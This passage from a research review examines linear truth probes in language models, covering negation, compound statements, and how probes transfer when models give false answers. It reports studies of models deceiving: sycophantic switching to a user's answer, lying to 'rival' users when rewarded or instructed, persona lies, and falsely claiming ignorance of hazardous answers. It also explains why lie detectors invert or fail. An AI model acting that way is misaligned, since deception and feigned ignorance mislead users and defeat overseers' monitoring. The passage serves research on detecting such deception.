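The direction from plain statements ranks the negated statements backwards, while t_G ranks all four statements correctly. If t_P were (0, 1), the plain direction would be (1, 1) and both negated statements would score 0. By the same arithmetic as for truth and close association, the plain direction ranks negated statements backwards whenever t_P is longer than t_G and correctly whenever t_G is longer, whatever the angle between them.

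Performance on the source doesn't determine which case applies. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, lengths of 1 for t_G and 2 for t_P give an AUROC of 0.999 on plain statements and 0.03 on negated ones. Swapping the lengths keeps the AUROC on plain statements at 0.999 but raises it to 0.97 on negated ones.

The model also shows why balanced sources help. If a share q of the source is plain, and half of each kind is true, the difference in means points along

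t_G + (2q − 1) t_P

With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, t_P cancels. With 97% plain statements, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, 94% of it remains (97% minus 3%). Their probes were neural networks, which don't have to follow this formula, but it gives a rough idea of how little 550 negations would change them.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions to labeled statements on six topics at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. AUROC along t_P was also close to 1 for plain statements, but close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pattern in five other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

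They trained four classifiers on equal numbers of plain and negated statements and tested them on topics left out of training. Logistic regression averaged 94.6% accuracy, difference in means 92.2% and CCS 84.8%. Their own classifier, which scores a text along t_G and adjusts the threshold for negation, reached 93.9%. CCS was the only unsupervised method and varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. It still did far better than Levinstein and Herrmann's version, so CCS can work on pairs made with "not".

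Some of the remaining errors came from thresholds. Bürger and colleagues' classifier mislabeled about 200 of the 1,496 city statements, all of them false statements classified as true, even though t_G perfectly separated the true city statements from the false ones.

The two directions don't capture everything that separates true from false statements. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, true and false city statements were still separable, but the direction that separated them failed on other topics. This fits the view of Ying and colleagues that general and narrow truth directions coexist. t_G may also be a blend of narrower features. A reader raised this possibility in response to the online summary of *Truth is Universal*, worrying that the features might no longer vary together on, say, French text. Bürger replied that he couldn't rule it out, though t_G had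 still worked under several large changes of setting, and translating the statements into German had lowered accuracy by only a few points.

*Social Priors* (2026) provides newer evidence for t_G. It fitted the same model with labels to Qwen3-32B and found an AUROC of 1.0 within both plain and negated statements. Across 15 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B, the median AUROC on other statements was 0.96. But at a threshold that misclassified 1% of one class, the direction caught only half of the other class in the median version, so it would still miss a lot as a detector.

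### What principal components should find

The two-direction model makes definite predictions for unsupervised methods. Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles, the source has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, half of each kind are true, and no other feature varies more.

| Vectors given to PCA | Variation from truth | First component |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements only | (t_G + t_P)(t_G + t_P)ᵀ | t_G + t_P |
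| Both forms, each dataset centred separately | t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ | The longer of the two |
| True and false versions of the same form, subtracted in random order | 4(t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ) | The longer of the two |
| Each statement minus its own negation, average removed | 4 t_G t_Gᵀ | t_G |

The last row is contrast-pair PCA with pairs formed by adding "not" instead of "Yes" and "No". A statement and its negation share the same underlying claim, so the t_P term has the same sign in both and cancels in their difference. This may be the best argument for using negation pairs in truth probes, and it also applies to a linear version of CCS.

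Plain PCA and LAT have no such protection. When trained only on affirmative statements, both return the mixture t_G + t_P, which may reverse true and false on negated ones. When the source data contains both forms, subtracting one overall mean doesn't remove the difference between sentences with and without "not". LAT's random pairing also keeps this difference, because half the pairs contain one sentence of each form. The first component may then detect only the word "not".

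If the source is unbalanced, the component mixes t_G and t_P even when the researcher centres each form separately. With three plain statements for every negated one, and lengths of 1 for t_G and 1.5 for t_P, the component tilts 25 degrees from t_P towards t_G but still inverts on negated statements.

The usual rule for choosing a component's sign also fails when the component is close to t_P. On a balanced set of labelled examples, one sign fits the plain statements and the opposite sign fits the negated ones, so both signs fit the full set about equally well.

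Bürger and colleagues found t_G with PCA after averaging the true and the false activations separately within each dataset. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and the second had 0.97 with t_P. But this averaging requires labels and removes nearly all the variation unrelated to truth. In the unaveraged activations, the two components accounted for only about 10% of the variance, so the result doesn't show that an unsupervised search would find t_G.

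The closest test of a LAT-like method comes from Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. Vicidomini subtracted the activations of paired sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", then took the leading direction of the differences without removing their average. The procedure doesn't need to know which sentence in a pair is true, though somebody had to know in order to write the pairs. It has no LAT template, and it doesn't normalise the differences. (When Vicidomini did normalise them in four models, the new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.966 with the old one.)

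In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction derived from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G reached 0.954. The true-minus-false gaps for plain and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If those gaps are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G and, by the third row of the table, should be the leading direction. As expected, the leading direction on pairs from both forms was close to t_P, with a cosine similarity of 0.959, compared with 0.157 for t_G.

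This result comes from one small model, but it directly shows an unsupervised search failing on data that contains a good general truth direction. None of these negation studies ran LAT itself or contrast-pair PCA.

### Larger models and later layers

A direction learned from plain statements fails worse in some models than in others. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of supervised probe on plain statements and tested them on negations of the same statements. They tested no unsupervised directions. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

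| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the direction from plain statements and the general direction become more consistent as models become more capable, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. The trend is clear, but the threshold for success is low, at an AUROC of 0.55. In the two-direction model, meeting this threshold means only that t_G is longer than t_P.

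The choice of layer may also partly explain the trend. Bao and colleagues read one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Poulis and colleagues read every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with supervised probes only. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on other plain ones. On negated city statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers.

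The lengths of the two directions also change with this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues happened to observe at layer 12. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at about the same depth, so their four successes out of six may be due as much to the choice of layer as to the model.

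The model probably computes association first and truth later, as the plots of LLaMA-2-13B had suggested. Moving a few layers could therefore switch the first component of PCA on same-form pairs from t_P to t_G with no change in the data. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, meaning whether a sentence contains a negation. That can't be quite right, because a probe that detected only "not" would have an AUROC of 0.5 on negated statements, not 0.

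### "And", "or" and counting

Compound statements are an easier test than negated ones, even though they look more complicated. Making one part of an "and" or "or" statement true never makes the whole statement false, so a probe can do well by adding up the truth of the parts.

Marks and Tegmark built their "and" statements from parts that were each true with probability 0.71, and their "or" statements from parts that were each true with probability 0.29, so that half the compounds of each kind were true. A probe that counted the true parts would have a perfect AUROC on either dataset without responding to "and" or "or". A probe that depended only on the last part would still reach 0.79. The counting probe would need a different threshold for each dataset, because an "and" statement needs two true parts and an "or" statement needs only one. With the right threshold for "and", it would classify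 only 59% of the "or" statements correctly.

This fits the generally good results on compounds. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the source improved the separation of true and false compounds, and that also adding compounds helped only a little. Their classifier transferred to compounds better than logistic regression or CCS. Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on single statements, scored above 0.5 on both "and" and "or" statements for every topic in Llama-3.1-8B, but did better on "and" for three of the six topics. The counting argument doesn't explain that difference, or why "and" statements were such a good source in mishajw's comparison while "or" statements were not.

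A harder test would use only compounds with exactly one true part, which are false when joined by "and" and true when joined by "or". Poulis and colleagues ran a similar test with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. One more German city in the list can make a true statement false, so adding up the truth values of the parts no longer works.

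At layer 25, probes trained on plain city statements transferred well to negations, to "and" statements and to "exactly 2" of two cities, which is equivalent to an "and". They did much worse when the list had five cities. Training on the two-city version didn't help. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version itself. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities. Arithmetic showed a similar limit. Probes trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city tasks, but probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

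Asking the model to judge the statement improved some of these transfers. With an instruction such as "Is the following correct?", the one-operation probes reached 1.0 on the simple city tasks and the two-operation probes reached 0.96, up from a weak result without it. The harder counting tasks didn't improve. LAT's template is also used to prompt the model for a judgement, so it might bring a similar benefit.

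Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variance at layer 25 lay along each supervised direction and how much lay along the orthogonal direction with the most variance.

| Share of variance (%) | Truth direction | Largest direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain city statements | 17.0 | 29.3 |
| Negated city statements | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Two city statements joined with "and" | 29.3 | 18.5 |
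| Counting among five cities | 1.1 | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0 | 32.6 |

If the data vary more along the truth direction than along any direction at right angles to it, the first principal component must lie within 45 degrees of the truth direction. This condition holds for negated statements and statements joined by "and", so plain PCA has a reasonable chance of finding the truth direction there. On the counting and arithmetic tasks, the first component is almost certainly a different direction, though a supervised probe can still extract a good deal about which statements are true.

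## Transfer to settings where the model says false things

A direction found on truthful text may not work when the model's output is false, even if the model's activations still contain the right answer. When a model answers correctly, the true answer is also the one it is about to give, so a direction that tracks only the upcoming answer looks the same as one that tracks truth. When the context calls for a false answer, the direction that tracks the output reverses its predictions, while the truth direction still classifies correctly.

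### Misleading prompts

In early tests, researchers tried to mislead the model using only the prompt. Burns and colleagues placed a list of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of most models' own answers changed by no more than about three points, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Two methods that find a direction without labels were less affected on UnifiedQA. The accuracy of contrast-pair PCA fell from 78.8% to 76.7%, and that of contrast-consistent search (CCS) rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

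A list of correct answers had a similar effect on the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers, so the drop may not mean that the model was imitating falsehoods. CCS's accuracy held up when Burns and colleagues used activations from the encoder, which processes the question, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when they used activations from the decoder, which generates the answer.

Zou and colleagues also found that biased prompts reduced LAT's accuracy less when it read the activation at the word "truthfulness" than at the last token, where the activation may contain more information about the model's upcoming output.

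### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets. This produced 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a flawed rule when it names Bob. Bob accepts a sum only if it equals the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. He says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern one, and he calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. These rules sometimes give the right answer, so reversing Bob's answers would not recover the truth.

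The main test finds a direction on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a case where people can check only easy answers and the model is reliable only where they can check. Mallen and colleagues score each probe by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it recovers, which is Garg's formula applied to AUROC. The ceiling is the AUROC of a supervised probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a supervised probe trained to predict Bob's answers on his prompts, then scored against the truth. On hard questions the floor averages 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 recovers half the gap.

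| Share of the gap recovered (%) | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | All examples to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, supervised | 81 | 68 | – |
| Difference in means, supervised | 76 | 69 | – |
| LDA, supervised | 73 | 60 | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, supervised | 89 | 75 | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs, supervised | 85 | 72 | – |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 66 | 54 | 36 |
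| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |

In the main test, every method recovered more than half the gap, so directions from truthful prompts still carried substantial information about truth when the model's answers were wrong. Contrast-pair PCA and CCS had an AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the best supervised probe.

The supervised probes on contrast pairs are the fairest comparison for the two unsupervised methods, because all four read the activation at the answer token. That position did not match the models' fine-tuning, but this disadvantage applied to all four probes. Labels accounted for about 20 points of the gap. Part of this advantage may come from the data format, since the supervised probes received both activations of a pair side by side and so had twice as many input coordinates.

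The averages hide large differences between datasets. On addition, contrast-pair PCA recovered 92% of the gap in the main test, more than any supervised probe. On the hemisphere questions it recovered 38%, against 90% for ordinary logistic regression, and on questions about whether one sentence implies another it recovered 37% against 83%. (For two datasets, on capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the individual percentages mean little.)

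The table's last column tests the main argument for unsupervised methods, which is that they can search questions nobody can label. Both methods did much worse searching all the examples, even with correct labels to set the sign, than searching only Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

One likely reason for the drop is the character's name. The gap between the two answer words could depend on whether the prompt names "Alice" or "Bob", as it did with "Banana" and "Shed". This variation is absent when every prompt names Alice.

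Unsupervised directions had one advantage, which was that if they worked well on Alice's easy questions, they nearly always worked on Bob's prompts too. Supervised probes were less predictable, and in later layers some that had done very well on Alice's questions matched Bob's wrong answers. The truth could still be recovered from Bob's prompts, since a supervised probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on them with correct labels recovered 98% of the gap.

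### How much the template matters

In the main experiments, Mallen and colleagues used the same template for every question in a dataset. They also tried at least ten different templates per dataset on one model, Mistral 7B. In a third version, they placed varied text inside a fixed frame that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?"

| Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions (%) | One template | Varied templates | Varied text in a fixed frame |
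|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-pair PCA, from Alice's easy questions | 59 | 6 | 64 |
| Contrast-pair PCA, from all examples | 35 | −5 | 67 |
| CCS, from Alice's easy questions | 67 | −1 | 52 |
| CCS, from all examples | 23 | −5 | 39 |
| Logistic regression, supervised | 63 | 70 | 57 |

Varied wording made both unsupervised methods useless but did not hurt logistic regression. Theory predicts this, because varied templates add variance unrelated to truth, and a probe can learn to ignore it only from labels. The fixed frame restored most of the lost performance. With the frame, contrast-pair PCA did slightly better when run on all the examples than on only Alice's easy ones, which reverses the discouraging result from the main experiments.

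The result comes from one model, but it is the study's best evidence for LAT's approach of asking for a judgement at the end of a fixed template. Mallen and colleagues did not test LAT itself.

They also used the directions to detect that something had changed, without trying to recover the right answer. They recorded each probe's scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and flagged examples far from its centre. With contrast-pair PCA, this separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.91, close to the 0.95 of the best supervised probes. The AUROC was only 0.76 and 0.73 on the capitals and authors datasets, where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes. This suggests that the detector was not simply responding to the name, since it would then have worked equally well on every dataset.

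### Lies to please the user and lies on request

The model's mistakes in Bob's contexts come from fine-tuning, and the name "Bob" in the prompt signals them. Ying and colleagues studied a less artificial case, in which Llama-3.3-70B abandons its own answer to agree with a user. All of their own probes were supervised.

The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any context, then asked them again with a short biography of an expert user who states an answer. The model switched from its original answer to the user's in 8.5% of cases, and did so less often when it had been confident. Each of these sycophantic lies is paired with an honest reply to the same question, in which the user favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both replies, so a probe can't tell the lie from the honest reply by detecting agreement.

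The probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths transfer well from one type to another, but they performed close to chance on these pairs. They transferred better to some existing tests of deception, including insider trading and deliberate underperformance on an evaluation.

The probes were also close to chance on a dataset that Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted. Each example is the dishonest instruction from LAT's honesty recipe followed by a true or false statement. Because the user expects falsehoods, the researchers count the true statements as lies.

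Under that labelling, a perfect detector of literal truth would rank the statements in reverse and get an AUROC of 0, while a perfect detector of what the user expects would get 1. The probes trained on the five truth types scored about 0.55, so they detected neither well. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. A score below 0.5 was expected because its training labels marked false statements as honest, but a probe that had learned literal truth from those labels would have scored near 0.

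### Base and chat models

Ying and colleagues compared several base Llama models, which only predict text, with the chat versions produced by further training. When they trained probes on every truth type except the ethical one and tested them on sycophantic lies, the AUROC was 0.74 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models. In the chat versions, it fell to 0.59 and 0.62, respectively. Consistent with this drop, the angles between the sycophancy probe and the probes for other types of truth were larger in the chat models.

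The researchers suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison can't establish the cause, since training that rewards agreement could change the behaviour and the activations separately. The effect was also less robust in Qwen models, where it appeared only when the researchers constrained logistic regression more strongly. A score of 0.74 is weak for a lie detector, so chat training explains only part of the failure.

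### General and specific directions

To separate general directions from domain-specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this. The first direction worked across domains, with accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and so did the next few. After they removed these and the directions that several domains shared, probes trained on a single domain still did well there but fell to chance on the others.

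They conclude that the same activations contain some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in a few related domains and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain finds a mix of these directions, which may or may not transfer. On this view, domain-specific directions may exist even when a probe transfers successfully.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, adding a specific direction to the activations raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The questions were factual, which gave an advantage to specific directions found on facts. Even so, the researchers suspect that general directions are suitable for monitoring a model but not for changing what it does.

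When Ying and colleagues plotted their data to check it, true and false points were thoroughly mixed along the directions of greatest variance. This may be the most important finding for LAT and PCA. The researchers take it as a sign that the datasets are well controlled, with truth lying along directions of smaller variance. It also means that plain PCA would probably have failed on these datasets even without transfer.

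### When truth and the expected answer are the same label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's training data can make it invert when a model deceives. This inversion can give the impression that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the experiment, a system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter from a code that changes on every trial, so no letter is tied to either value.

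On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those trials could therefore be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally trials can't resolve the ambiguity, and neither can a perfect score on held-out ally trials.

The aliasing leads to an exact identity. Training on ally trials with the true bit as the label is the same calculation as training with the prescribed answer as the label, so both produce the same scores. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, and swapping the labels turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. On rival trials, therefore,

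AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe that scores 0.006 at detecting truth scores 0.994 at detecting the prescribed answer, so the low score alone can't show that information about truth is gone.

To separate the labels, Jayabahu trained a second set of probes on ally and rival trials together, always labeled with the true bit. All the probes were supervised, and the table gives their AUROC on rival trials at the last layer.

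| Model and source of the deception | False answers to rivals (%) | Probe from ally trials | Probe from both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, average of three runs | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but with one fixed answer to all rivals | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |

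The true bit was still perfectly readable in every row, including those where the ally probe inverted almost completely. In Gemma-2-9B, the ally probe still worked at layer 16 of 42 and collapsed only in deeper layers. Mallen and colleagues had also found that probes followed the model's output mainly in later layers, which is further reason to read the middle layers.

The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples and also saw labelled deception, so the table doesn't show how much of their success comes from separating the labels. A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. When Jayabahu made an instructed Gemma-2-9B infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is better evidence that the probe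 can read a computed fact, although this model answered many rivals truthfully.

Refitting a probe for each new prompt can also make it look as if some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. Jayabahu worded an instruction to deceive rivals in 14 ways, gave each version to Llama-3.1-8B, and trained a new ally probe for each. The AUROC of these probes on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. An ally probe trained only on a reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same prompts. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, even though both were perfect on ally trials.

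LAT and PCA are subject to aliasing even though they find their axis without labels. The arithmetic is the same as for negated statements. Suppose truth changes an activation by t, the prescribed answer changes it by p, and t and p are at right angles. Even if nothing else in the data varies, an unsupervised search on ally trials finds the direction t + p, which inverts on rival trials whenever p is longer than t.

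For negation, pairing each statement with its negation cancels the unwanted feature. Contrast pairs don't cancel the unwanted feature here, because the two answers to a question differ both in truth and in whether the context prescribes them. Adding rival trials without labels is also risky, since PCA would then return whichever of t and p is longer. Contrast-pair PCA succeeded on Bob's prompts, which suggests that t was usually longer in the layers Mallen and colleagues chose.

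### Conspiracy theorists, wizards and medieval physicians

Role-play is a more natural source of falsehood than a secret bit. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The researchers wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a British wizard and a medieval physician. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as the persona. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona.

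They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the persona's beliefs. Whether playing a flat-earther counts as lying matters little for a truth probe, because the persona's answer is false either way.

In this data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could do well just by detecting which system prompt was used. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt. The persona's false answer is then both more likely and a better fit to the instructions than the true answer, so a probe that tracks either property will rate the false answer as the true one.

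They tested eight probes from earlier work. Five were supervised logistic regressions, trained on simple factual statements or on various kinds of honest and deceptive replies. Two subtracted the activations of two opposite answers to a single question, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" Only one, LAT's honesty recipe, used principal components. It compares honest and dishonest instructions and is only partly unsupervised.

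### What the probes tracked instead of truth

To find out why probes failed, von Klinski and colleagues built three small datasets that set truth against another property:

- **Likelihood.** The conversation is a game that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds of wrong answers, the false reply is always the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 times 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
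- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in, say, square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for the researchers' new probe and five others. They adapted the factual-statement probe to a chat format.

| Probe | Original prompts | Both answers after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
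|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe, supervised | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Factual statements, supervised | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest chat replies, supervised | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Reply to "Did you lie?", supervised | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| LAT's honesty recipe | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
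| "Are you a helpful AI?", one pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |

Most of the earlier probes did well on the original prompts, but several did much worse when both answers followed the persona prompt. On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes inverted, scoring a wrong answer in the right brackets higher than a right answer in the wrong brackets. The exception had ranked answers the wrong way round on the original prompts.

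Aliasing offers a simple explanation in the case of LAT's honesty recipe, which uses only true statements. A true statement complies with an instruction to be honest and violates one to be dishonest, so honesty and obedience have the same label throughout the data, and the first component can't distinguish them.

Obedience doesn't fully explain the recipe's scores, though, because it still scored 0.824 when the persona prompt made the false answer the obedient one. In an extra test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the true answer is also the obedient one. Most probes scored higher than with the persona prompt, but the honesty recipe dropped to 0.602. Much of its 0.921 on the original prompts therefore probably came from differences between the system prompts. The recipe did worse on the other models when both answers followed the persona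 prompt, falling from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3 and from 0.931 to 0.547 on Gemma 4.

### The simple probe that did best

The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts and read at the token that ends the model's turn. Its training data contains true and false statements, their negations, and "forced-opposite" questions, in which a system prompt tells the model always to give the answer that happens to be wrong, such as "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The answer that follows the system prompt is therefore always false, even though the model is more likely to give it. The data includes both possible answers to these questions, labelled by whether they are correct.

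The new probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are not very surprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to separate truth from likelihood and compliance. The persona results are more impressive, since the training data contains no personas. When both answers followed the persona prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. A probe trained on truthful and dishonest chat replies scored slightly higher on Gemma 3 (0.934), but the new probe was the only one to score at least 0.900 on both versions of the data in all three models.

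The researchers also changed one factor at a time. A probe trained on bare factual statements and read at their last token scored 0.628 on the original persona data. Reading the end-of-turn token instead raised the score to 0.900. Adding a chat format did not change this score, and adding forced-opposite questions raised it to 0.980. The change of token therefore accounted for most of the gain on persona answers, while the forced-opposite questions raised the compliance test score from 0.105 to 1.000.

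Fictional worlds remained the hardest setting. On Gemma 3, the probe's AUROC for the British wizard was only 0.693 when both answers followed the persona prompt. On Gemma 4, the probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but 0.171 on persona answers, so it must track some further property that the tests miss and nobody has identified.

These researchers did not test unsupervised probes with forced-opposite questions added to the source data. Adding them would break the link between truth and obedience, but because PCA uses no labels, it could still pick up obedience instead of truth if obedience varied more.

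### Lies that use the same words as honest answers

Another way to avoid truth labels is to compare roles. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, had models play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average activation of the honest group from that of the deceptive group. The result is a difference in means, not a principal component, but it uses no labelled lies. The choice of roles also fixes the direction's sign.

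They tested these directions on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced themselves. In one of its datasets, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it can in fact answer. On this dataset, an earlier published direction of this kind had an AUROC of 0.148 for Llama-3.3-70B, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The deceptive characters used to derive that direction withheld or twisted information, but none pretended to be ignorant.

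Al Zami and colleagues added characters who deny what they know, along with honest counterparts. In the middle layer of three of the four models, the new direction transferred across the benchmark better than supervised probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on Qwen. On Llama, a supervised probe trained on several datasets at once did about as well when the researchers excluded the dataset of false denials.

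The improvement on false denials came from detecting denials of knowledge rather than lies. A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 on that dataset, because nearly all the lies are denials and many of the honest replies are not. To remove this difference, the researchers selected the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, the role-based directions did no better on these replies than random directions could.

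A direction based on whether the model knows the answer worked better. The researchers took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. But when the threshold was set to flag 1% of a dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.
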